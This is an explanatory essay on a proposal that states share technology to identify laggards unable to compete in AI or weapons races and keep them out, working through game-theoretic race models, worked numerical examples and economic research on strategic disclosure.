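# Sharing technology to identify states that cannot compete and keep them out of risky races

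## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

A technology race is a competition between states to be the first to develop a powerful new technology. The usual example is the race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and some scholars expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to produce another. In the more familiar arms race, two states build more of a weapon that both already have. Each additional warship makes a fleet slightly stronger, whereas an almost finished atomic bomb adds almost nothing to a state's power until the last breakthrough, which shifts the balance of power at once, so being first matters a great deal. The state that is ahead in a technology race is the leader, the state that is behind is the laggard, and the distance between them in knowledge or research capability is the capability gap.

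Work on a new technology can also create shared risk, the danger that it goes wrong and harms rivals and bystanders as well as the state doing the work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts how the physicist Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some of his colleagues stayed uneasy until the first test in 1945, and they went ahead with it partly because the United States feared a German bomb. Checking for such dangers slows a state down in the race, so states face a safety-performance trade-off, a choice between making a technology safer and developing it faster.

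An example with invented numbers shows why a weaker state may take a risk that leaves the two states worse off overall. Suppose each state values winning at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 0.1. The leader works carefully and its technology never fails. The laggard has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it is careful. If it skips its safety tests, that chance rises to 15 per cent, but half of its victories end in disaster. The laggard's expected value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 if it is careful and 0.075 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.160 if it skips the tests. It therefore skips them, although it still has an 85 per cent chance of losing, and both states now face a 7.5 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard gains 0.015, while the leader's expected value falls from 0.955 to about 0.858, a loss more than six times as large.

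Much of the laggard's incentive to cut corners comes from hostility toward the leader. Scholars of these races use the term enmity, written η, for how much a state loses when its rival wins instead of it. In the example, η is 0.9, so the laggard values the leader's victory at 0.1. If η were 0.1, the laggard would value that victory at 0.9. Running its tests would then be worth 0.905 and cutting corners 0.840, so it would run the tests. Stafford and colleagues make the same point about real states, arguing that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

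When enmity is high, though, the leader loses far more from the laggard's gamble than the laggard gains. Both could therefore benefit from a bargain in which the leader gives the laggard something in return for staying out of the race.

### The sentence and its source

The proposal is that states share technology to find out which of them cannot compete and to keep those states out of dangerous races. It appears in a single sentence in the conclusion of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a peer-reviewed article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a mathematical model of how states' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects the danger of a race, and found that such knowledge can make a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. They infer that policy could help, and suggest that states might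 agree on technology sharing or on "transfers" as a way "to identify incapable laggards and prevent them from racing". They do not define "incapable laggard", which is best understood as a state so far behind that it has little or no chance of winning. They also do not describe how such an agreement would work.

Just before that sentence, the paper gives the example of the race for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly rather than give up, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities.

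The missile race is an awkward fit for the proposal. By 1961 an honest Soviet disclosure would have shown that the Soviet Union was behind, at least in numbers of missiles. Much of the American build-up, which passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, also consisted of stockpiling an existing weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from a technology race. Disclosing one's progress is also different from sharing technology. The missile race may show that false beliefs about a rival are dangerous, but it is not an example of a leader sharing technology to correct them.

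Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) for the idea of an agreement. The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. Stafford and Trager model a similar exchange for AI, in which the laggard stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that both sides would accept this under some conditions, which depend heavily on the size of the capability gap.

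Their paper is a draft from July 2022, labelled preliminary, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it under a slightly different subtitle, and no later version seems to have appeared under either. Robert Trager, a political scientist, is an author of both papers and of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so the idea comes from one small circle of researchers. They have also considered other remedies. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the 2023 article, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggested that races in which the losers also cause risk may need a multilateral regulatory regime that takes account of the laggards' greater willingness to cut corners.

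The proposal is a suggestion drawn from two models, and Stafford and Trager write that their analysis "does not lead to firm policy conclusions". They suggest that in practice a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule, and that an international body might broker the exchange. But they leave open how to measure a unit of research in the real world, and without such a measure the two sides could not easily agree on what the leader owes.

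### Two tasks: information and inducement

The sentence combines two tasks that need different tools. The first is to identify the states that cannot compete, and the second is to make it worthwhile for them to stay out of the race.

The invented numbers can be extended to show when information alone keeps a laggard out of the race and when an inducement is needed. Suppose that racing reduces a state's payoff by 0.03, and that a laggard that stays out gets 0.1, the value to it of the leader's victory. The laggard from the earlier example races, because racing gives it 0.160 − 0.03 = 0.130. A much weaker laggard, with a 3 per cent chance of winning if it cuts corners, gets only 0.112 − 0.03 = 0.082 from racing and would do better to stay out. But if it cannot tell which of the two positions it is in, and thinks them equally likely, it expects 0.106 from racing and joins in. Accurate information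 would keep this weaker state out without any inducement. The stronger laggard would race even with accurate information, so it needs an inducement worth at least 0.03. The leader would still gain after providing that much, since the laggard's absence is worth about 0.14 to it.

The word "identify" also leaves open who should learn what. In the missile example, the state that believes it is behind would learn how strong its rival is. But a leader deciding whom to compensate needs to know how weak the laggard is. Compensating a state that would have stayed out anyway is a waste, and a state that hopes for compensation has a reason to look more dangerous than it is. Game theorists call information private when each state knows only its own capability, and public when each knows both. A full version of the proposal would have to start from private information and explain how the offer of technology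 changes what each state knows.

Neither model uses an offer of technology to identify states that cannot compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what states know but don't let them make or accept offers. Stafford and Trager let the leader make an offer, but in their main model both states already know how far apart they are, so the leader doesn't need the offer to find out whether its rival can compete.

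Combining the two papers would require reconciling how they treat capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a fixed endowment that reflects such things as national income and military spending, while Stafford and Trager treat it as a stock of discoveries that grows with research. A leader can share its discoveries but not the size of its economy, so a state that lags because its economy is small may still lag after receiving the technology.

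The inducement could take several forms, and the word "transfers" is ambiguous. The sentence presents transfers as an alternative to sharing technology, which suggests money, but elsewhere in the same article Emery-Xu and colleagues write of "technology transfers" to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager distinguish the two. In a technology-sharing agreement, the leader passes on some technology and the laggard gives up pursuing another. A wealth transfer is a payment, without technology, for staying out of the race. They also mention an intermediate arrangement, in which the leader lets the laggard use a technology without learning how it works, for instance through an online interface.

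No court or government can force the two states to honor their agreement. It therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. In the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, a laggard that cheats stops receiving technology, and if the leader stops sharing, the laggard starts racing again. If the laggard is very weak, that threat gives the leader little reason to keep sharing. The states that information alone would keep out of the race may therefore be poor partners for a bargain, unless the leader has some other reason to share, such as fear of the accidents that even a weak competitor could cause.

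### Three ways of not racing

"Preventing" a laggard from racing may mean getting it to leave a race it has joined, getting it to take fewer risks while it stays in, or keeping it from entering at all. Evidence that a policy achieves one of these is not evidence that it achieves the others.

A discouraged competitor leaves the race. In one version of the race that Stafford and Trager analyse, the laggard does research until the gap reaches a certain size and then drops out for good. Stafford and colleagues compare such states to runners. Those far behind accept that they cannot win, while those somewhat closer know that they still have a chance, but only if they cut corners. A state that drops out keeps what it has learned, and in practice it might return.

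The model in the 2023 article can show only one of the three possibilities, a laggard that stays in the race but takes fewer risks. Each state in the model chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states compete. They acknowledge this assumption in their conclusion, where they write that if states had to pay for research, the best choice for some might be to stay out altogether. They also point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Their remark about preventing laggards from racing therefore goes beyond what they modelled.

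To make racing safer, the leader would instead share methods of preventing accidents, without asking other states to withdraw. Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even in the fiercest periods of the Cold War. This cooperation did not lead either country to give up its weapons. Ding finds the wider record of such transfers mixed.

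Stafford and Trager's bargain centres on keeping the laggard out of the race entirely, so that it does no research from the start. This outcome is also the hardest to credit to an agreement. In their model, a laggard that is far enough behind will sometimes stay out even if the leader shares nothing, provided the immediate rewards of research are low. An observer cannot distinguish such a state from one that the bargain kept out, so counting the states that abstain does not measure the effect of sharing technology.

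The safety gained by keeping a laggard out of a race depends on where the risk arises. Stafford and Trager assume that any state doing research may cause an accident that harms both, so every state that stops makes the world somewhat safer, however poor its chances of winning. In the basic version of the 2023 model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, so a state that is almost certain to lose adds little danger of its own. The invented numbers use this second assumption. Keeping out a laggard with a 15 per cent chance of winning removes a 7.5 per cent risk of disaster, while keeping out one with a 3 per cent chance removes a 1.5 per cent risk. On that assumption, the least capable laggards are the easiest to keep out, but their absence also matters least, unless the leader has been cutting corners too for fear of them.

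## Does knowing who is behind make a race safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues built their model on an older, simpler one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the older model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman noted that the same reasoning applies to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first. They were surprised to find that the danger of a disaster increases as the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

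Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high and a small lead in performance all but guarantees victory. In less predictable races, states are safer if each knows how strong its rival is, so finding out who is behind and announcing it is not always a mistake.

### When the better performer always wins

The older model is easiest to follow with two states. Each has a research capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. The technology works with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins both states.

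If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. A disaster gives both 0. At the highest enmity, η = 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a state as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Complete safety reduces a state's performance by one unit. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible state can beat the strongest by skipping tests that the strongest runs. If μ is 5, most gaps in capability are too wide to close this way. The disaster risks in this model are often near one half because a state that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. These risks are useful for comparing races, but they are not forecasts.

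Suppose first that information is public and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety is at most Δ/η. The leader chooses Δ/η, or complete safety if Δ is at least η. When the two states are nearly level, Δ is close to zero and the leader takes almost no precautions.

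Under private information, a state that cuts its safety a little can beat some rivals slightly stronger than itself, but it also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous. A weak state has much less to lose from this than a strong state, because it would win few races anyway. Armstrong and colleagues show that each state's best choice is a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.

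In another scenario, states do not know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety, μ/(2η), again up to a maximum of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this scenario as a lower limit on what states could know, since real governments have at least some idea of how to build the technology they are pursuing.

The table below applies the rules for private and public information to a leader with a capability of 1, when enmity is 0.9.

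| Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |

When capabilities are private, the leader cannot tell these rivals apart, so it takes the same risk against all of them. Disclosure makes the race safer if the laggard is far behind and more dangerous if it is close. Disclosure leaves the risk unchanged when the laggard has 1/(1 + η) of the leader's capability, which is about 53 per cent here. If two capabilities are picked at random, the lower is less than this share of the higher about 53 per cent of the time, so disclosure helps slightly more often than it hurts.

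The improvement in the upper rows comes from the leader. In this version of the race the leader always wins, so all the risk comes from the corners it cuts for fear that its rival will overtake it. Once it learns that the rival is weak, it has less to fear. The laggard's safety level is only 0.1 when the gap is 0.9, which does no harm only because the laggard never gets to use the technology. If the proposal worked this way, the leader would be the state that most needed to learn that a laggard was incapable.

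The same table shows how sharing technology could make a race more dangerous. If technology shared by the leader raised the laggard's capability from 0.3 to 0.5, and the laggard stayed in the race, the risk would double from 22 to 44 per cent. This would happen only if the shared technology were useful in the race itself. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares other discoveries, so the danger depends on how much those discoveries help with the technology that the laggard has promised to give up, and on whether it keeps the promise.

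### Averaging over all possible rivals

A government that adopted a general policy of openness would not know beforehand how large the gap would turn out to be. Both groups of researchers therefore compare the average risk over all possible pairs of states. When the better performer always wins and μ lies between η and 1 + η, the strategies above imply these averages:

- public information: η/μ − η²/(3μ²)
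- private information: 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η))

The private-information formula divides the average capability of the stronger of two randomly chosen states, 2μ/3, by 1 + η to give the winner's average safety. The public-information formula averages the leader's safety over all possible gaps, and small gaps count for more because they are more common. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model for competing firms and gives the same result for public information. For private information, Armstrong and colleagues print μ² where the formula for two teams should have 2μ. This must be a slip, because μ² does not follow from the strategy they derive.

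With enmity at 0.9, the formulas give the following risks. The last column uses the rule for states that know nothing about anyone's capability.

| Maximum capability, μ | Public information | Private information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 56.3% | 57.9% | 33.3% |
| 1.44 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 20.0% |
| 1.60 | 45.7% | 43.9% | 11.1% |

Public information is slightly safer when μ is 1.2 and slightly more dangerous when it is 1.6, and the two information conditions are equally risky at about 1.44. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead write that public information is riskier only if μ exceeds ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), which is 2.84 when η is 0.9. This conflicts with the risks their own results imply. The cube is probably a misprint for a square, which would make the condition correct for enmity up to about 0.62. Above that level, the threshold has to be calculated from the two formulas in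 the list.

Public information becomes the riskier scenario as μ grows because the danger falls more slowly there. As Armstrong and colleagues explain, a winner under private information is dangerous only if it has low capability, which means that both states drew low values. The chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μ². Under public information, a race is dangerous whenever the two states are close, however capable they are, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. For example, two very strong states would both be careful if they knew nothing of each other's capability, but would both cut corners if they learned that they were level.

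Identifying only the states that cannot compete, as the proposal suggests, may not avoid this problem. If an international body announced wide gaps and kept quiet about narrow ones, states that knew its policy would infer from its silence that they were close, and the leader would again have reason to cut its safety. Neither model includes such selective disclosure, so the averages don't measure how much of the benefit would remain.

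### Decisiveness and luck

In the older model, the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. In their 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues call this assumption extreme, because research involves luck and no single measure of performance settles who gets there first. The 2023 model replaces it with a formula for the chance that state i beats state j:

Pr(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

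Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the two performances, and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the states do. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, about 65 per cent when m is 6, and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the formula becomes the older model, in which the better performer always wins.

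Emery-Xu and colleagues connect decisiveness with how well researchers understand the path to the technology. Decisiveness is low when researchers must search among many ideas without knowing which will work, as when early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It is high when the new technology is a further step in a familiar line of development. Emery and colleagues applied the same distinction to AI. They argued that the race is less decisive if progress depends on finding new algorithms than if it depends on running known algorithms with more computing power.

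The main simulation sets μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9. For most values of m, raising decisiveness raises the risk, because cutting corners then increases the chance of winning by more. Public information is safer than private information up to about m = 6 and riskier above that. In the 2022 draft, the risk at m = 4 is about 31 per cent under public information and 36 per cent under private information. At m = 7, the figures are 47 and 45 per cent.

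In this example, disclosure raises or lowers the risk by a few percentage points, while increasing decisiveness from 4 to 7 adds 16 points under public information. With these parameters, the two scenarios happen to be almost equally risky at unlimited decisiveness, both near 49.5 per cent. In the simulation, openness therefore adds risk in races that are highly decisive but still partly decided by luck. A different μ or η would change where the two scenarios are equally risky.

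Close rivals explain most of the reversal. Under public information, two equal states each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, according to the equations in the draft, where m is decisiveness and η is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, each state's safety level is 0.56 when m is 4 and 0.32 when m is 7. States that know they are level respond strongly to decisiveness because each one's chance of winning depends heavily on what it does next. Under private information, nobody knows that the race is close, and the winner's average safety falls only from 0.64 to 0.55 over the same range. Lower decisiveness also lets reckless laggards win more often, but under public information the extra caution outweighs this effect.

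Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This timing makes it harder to identify incapable laggards when doing so would be useful, because few states are incapable in an uncertain race. When m is 4, a state that trails by 0.5 in performance still has a 12 per cent chance of winning, compared with 3 per cent when m is 7. A general policy of disclosure therefore helps most when a laggard could still win by luck. Once the laggard's position is hopeless, the same policy may reveal to other pairs of states that they are nearly level.

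### Enmity

Higher enmity makes states less careful in all three scenarios. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that enmity might be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would seriously weaken the loser. Even hostile states would have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. The researchers also find that in a highly decisive race, risk can approach its maximum even when enmity is fairly low.

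Disclosure also reduces risk less when enmity is higher, so it does least for the pairs of states that most need help. In the older model, with μ at 1.2 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 46.7 per cent under private information and 35.9 per cent under public information, a reduction of almost 11 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.9 disclosure removes less than 2 points, and at 1 it adds slightly to the risk. The laggard's break-even capability also falls as enmity rises, from 67 per cent of the leader's to 53 and then to 50 per cent. A laggard that hates the leader will take great risks to win, so it must be further behind before the leader can relax.

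Policy may also be able to lower enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, merging projects and sharing technologies or discoveries. This would be a separate reason to share technology, since sharing could make the loser less desperate without identifying who is behind or requiring anyone to leave the race. Their model does not test this idea, because they fix enmity beforehand and leave out sharing.

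Bova and colleagues study one way of changing the stakes, in which competing firms promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This narrows the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as a fall in enmity. Suppose enmity starts at 0.9, the winner gives away half the prize, and the firms value the donated half at 80 per cent of money they keep. Effective enmity drops to 0.5, and with μ at 1.2 the risk under public information drops from 56.3 to 35.9 per cent. Bova and colleagues also find that knowing each other's capabilities often makes firms willing to accept a wider range of such arrangements. However, their firms share the winnings of the race, and none of them leaves it.

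States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. In a further extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let this vary and find that races become safer when competitors mind disasters more on average. They suggest, by analogy with research on military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, but the extension assumes this and does not test it. If they are right, a careful leader would respond to a reckless rival by becoming less careful itself. A leader choosing which laggard to compensate would then need to know how much each one minds disasters as well as how capable it is.

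### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The analysis so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, with unlimited decisiveness and public information, a leader whose lead is larger than η chooses complete safety, and the risk is zero. The leader needs to know that the laggard is weak, but it gains nothing more if the laggard leaves the race.

The same is true in a race with more than two states. In the public-information version that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between first and second place, so removing the state in third place does not affect it, however reckless that state is. Removing the state in second place would help far more, but that state may be a serious competitor and would presumably want much more in return for staying out.

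Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that losers are harmless. Developing a technology may require a series of tests, each with some danger, and a state can cause an accident during its tests even if it later loses the race. In the extension, overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' choices:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

The weight γ runs from 0.5, where both states matter equally, to 1, where only the winner matters. In the simulations, risk rises as γ falls in all three information scenarios, at decisiveness levels of both 5 and 10.

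Part of the rise comes from what economists call a public-good problem. When safety depends on both states, each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the result, so it takes fewer of them. Suppose the states know nobody's capability, decisiveness is unlimited, μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 then reduces the safety level each state chooses from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 56 per cent.

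The rest arises because, as Emery and colleagues point out, losers tend to be weaker states, which cut more corners. Giving their choices more weight therefore lowers overall safety. The exception is under private information when enmity is below its maximum. The weakest states then become more careful, because they expect to lose and their own safety now affects what they get when they do. This makes moderately strong states the most dangerous, so the least capable laggard is not always the one most worth keeping out.

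Even so, the extension gives a leader a reason to care about a rival that cannot win. In the earlier case of a known gap of 0.9 and enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses complete safety and the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.1. If only the winner's safety counts, the risk is zero. It rises to 9 per cent if the laggard's choice has a weight of a tenth, and to 45 per cent if the weight is a half. These figures are rough because they hold the states' choices fixed, and both would choose differently once the loser's safety counted. But a leader with no rival would have no reason to take any risk, so the laggard's departure would remove the danger.

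Whether this applies to a technology depends on when the technology becomes dangerous. An experiment with a lethal pathogen can go wrong in any laboratory that attempts it, even one years behind. A weapon that is harmless until someone completes it is closer to the basic model. The extension treats γ as a fixed property of the technology, and the researchers do not estimate it for any real case.

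Having fewer competitors can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams increases the average danger when information is public or absent. Under private information, adding teams increases the danger when capability matters little, but can reduce it when capability matters a lot. In the latter case, weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. This result assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it is a weaker objection to keeping states out of races where losers are dangerous too.

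### A race that nobody can leave

Because both models keep every state in the race, they cannot show whether a state known to be behind would drop out. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix research budgets, so a state can respond to bad news only by changing its level of safety. A real government that learned it was hopelessly behind might instead cancel its programme or double its budget.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on the size of the market. A transfer that freed a laggard's money for research could therefore have an uncertain effect on safety, even if the laggard honoured the bargain.

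Other assumptions simplify the mathematics and may matter less: each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, both states feel the same enmity, and everyone knows how decisive the race is. The last is doubtful in practice. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut corners simply because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

A more serious difficulty comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race that unfolds over time. They found that when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. This need not contradict the earlier result, since the two models represent research and risk differently. But the claim that lopsided races are safer depends on which model is used, and it is least secure for bitter rivals.

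The 2023 model also assumes that each state's capability simply becomes visible, whereas real states decide what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, by the economist Haotian Ding (2026), studies a laboratory that makes this choice. It finds that news of a lead that a rival could still overturn can make the rival speed up, and notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it. These two responses match the two effects in the 2023 model.

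Finally, the states in the 2023 model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards, whereas the firms in newer models can. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) allows firms to stop, but each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and a firm that has stopped loses more the longer its rival continues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is great enough, both firms can keep to the pace of safety research, because each expects that exceeding that pace would make the other start racing.

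In that setting, secrecy is harmful even when the firms are level. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm can hide its latest progress for a fixed period. The longer the period, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint breaks down once the period passes a certain limit. A firm that is ahead may pause to let its rival catch up, after which the two proceed together. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one when states can watch each other and respond, although it is very dangerous when they choose only once.

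## How could sharing technology show which states cannot compete?

A state that shares technology reveals something about how much it has, and a state that accepts or refuses a deal reveals something about how likely it thinks it is to win. Economists have studied both effects among competing firms, partly to explain why companies publish research that their rivals can copy. Nobody seems to have fully applied this work to the proposal that states share technology to identify those that cannot compete, so applying the results to states involves some guesswork.

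Economics suggests four ways to show which states cannot compete. The leader could share technology to show a laggard how far behind it is. States could prove their own progress, so that observers would infer that those that stayed silent were weak. The leader could make an offer that only weak states would accept, which economists call screening. Inspectors could check what a state has and watch what it does with the technology it receives. The first method informs the laggard, while the others mostly inform the leader.

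### Showing the laggard how far behind it is

A laggard has good reason to doubt a leader that merely announces its lead. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, reports that Microsoft's competitors complained that it announced software it had not yet developed. Working technology is harder to fake than an announcement. Anton and Yao, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, argue that an innovator may gain by proving its strength, even if the disclosure gives a competitor knowledge.

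The drawback is that the laggard can use what it sees. Jansen (2023), in *Share to Scare*, weighs the two effects for a pair of firms. Each has privately found a way to make its product at a certain cost, and either shares the method or keeps it secret. No patent protects a shared method, so the rival copies it for nothing if it is better than its own. The firms then decide how much to produce. A firm that proves its costs are low persuades its rival to produce less, but it may also have lowered the rival's costs. If the rival keeps its own method secret, a firm gains from sharing when

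(β/2) × (c̄ − c) > the rival's average saving from copying

Here c is the firm's own cost, c̄ is the cost the rival assumes if the firm stays silent, and β, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two products compete.

Suppose the products are identical, so β is 1, and every cost from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the rival takes silence to mean an average cost of 0.5, even a firm with the best possible method keeps it secret, because it would gain 0.25 from discouraging the rival but lose 0.5 from the copying. If the rival takes silence to mean the worst possible cost, a firm with a cost of 0.5 shares, because it gains 0.25 and loses only 0.125. Jansen's model allows both outcomes, so the same leader might share everything or nothing, depending on how its rival interprets silence.

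Jansen also finds that a firm has the strongest incentive to share a middling technology. The best technology discourages the rival most, but it also gives the rival the most to copy. A leader that behaved this way would share some good work and hide its best, so the laggard might underestimate the gap. Sharing also discourages a rival only if the rival responds to a stronger competitor by competing less hard. When firms compete on price, each would rather look weak, because a rival that expects a tough competitor cuts its own price. Jansen notes that the main model can also describe a research race in which firms share designs and then choose how much to invest, but even there the discouraged rival invests less and does not drop out.

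Gill asks when disclosure makes a rival quit. A leader has an interim research result, rated from 0 to 1, and a follower will soon have its own. Each must then decide whether to pay for development. Publishing its result proves that the leader intends to continue, but also lets a follower with a worse result close part of the gap. Suppose that development costs 0.5, that each firm keeps 60 per cent of the value of its innovation if both finish, and that publication closes half the gap. Gill's formulas imply that the follower needs a result of about 0.67 to continue if the leader is certain to do so, but would continue with any result if the leader had quit. If the leader publishes a result of 0.7, a follower with a result of 0.4 rises to 0.55 and quits. If the leader publishes a result of 0.95, the same follower rises to 0.675 and continues.

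The leader in Gill's model may therefore publish a promising result and hide an excellent one. Publishing achieves nothing if development is so cheap that the follower would continue anyway.

A leader could avoid helping the laggard by proving what it can do without revealing how. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, gives the example of SpaceX, whose launches demonstrate its rockets without disclosing the technology behind them. In Kocourek's model, the race takes two breakthroughs, and a firm can reveal its first without leaking anything. The news discourages a rival that has not yet made its first breakthrough, but a rival that has made one works harder because it learns that the two are level. Revealing a breakthrough therefore benefits a firm only when research is so difficult that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If such a demonstration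 is enough to convince a laggard, the leader needs to share technology only as an inducement.

### When the news makes a rival speed up

News of a lead can also have the opposite effect. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds verified evidence of a danger in its own work decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The warning makes rushing look riskier, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

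In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory has reached an advanced stage and nothing if it has not. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. Without any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 overall by speeding up. If it saw a randomly chosen report of a real danger, it would put the chance that the laboratory was advanced at 70 per cent and expect to gain 1 overall. However, laboratories choose whether to report, and the advanced ones stay silent more often, so a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of a lead. In one version of the example, the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings.

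All this assumes that the rival could still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, speeding up would be worth less to the rival, so the same news would deter it. Ding cites two other papers from 2026 on this kind of deterrence. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing, in a newer paper with the same title as Kocourek's. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a technology is feasible and that the lead has grown. They find, in *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races*, that firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect.

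Proof that a technology is feasible can help a competitor that is behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage of research is. In this model, one firm's early success always helps its rival because it suggests that the stage is easier than it might have been.

A laggard that gives up on one approach may switch to another instead of quitting. In the model in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), firms can either search for a new technology that would speed up development or build the product directly with an old one. Under some conditions, a firm that learns of its rival's breakthrough stops searching and turns to the old technology, because it expects the rival to finish soon. Kim and Poggi assume that the old technology is always profitable, which rules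 out quitting. If the method a laggard switched to in a real race were less safe, showing the laggard that it was behind could add to the danger.

Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that when a strong rival disclosed that it had begun early-phase drug trials, this deterred a firm from investing in research in the same therapeutic area, while the same disclosure from a weak rival encouraged investment. A disclosure may therefore deter a laggard only if the laggard already sees the leader as strong.

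### Reading silence as weakness

Suppose three states have a 40, 15 and 5 per cent chance of winning a race. Each knows its own chance, can prove it and wants to look strong. An observer who could not tell them apart would give each the average chance, 20 per cent, so the strongest state proves that its chance is higher. If the other two stayed silent, the observer would give each their average, 10 per cent, so the state with a 15 per cent chance proves its chance too. Only the weakest state stays silent, so the observer can tell which one it is.

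Economists call this process unravelling. Jansen credits the result to Milgrom and Roberts (1986) and to Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), and lists its conditions. Everyone must know that the silent party has the information, the information must be verifiable, and disclosing it must cost nothing.

A technology race is unlikely to meet these conditions. A state that is behind may not know its chances, since they depend on the leader's secret progress. Disclosure also hurts the state that discloses if rivals can copy what they see. In Jansen's model, the two firms never both commit to sharing unless the law protects them well enough against copying, in which case they both share everything. States racing for a new weapon have no such protection.

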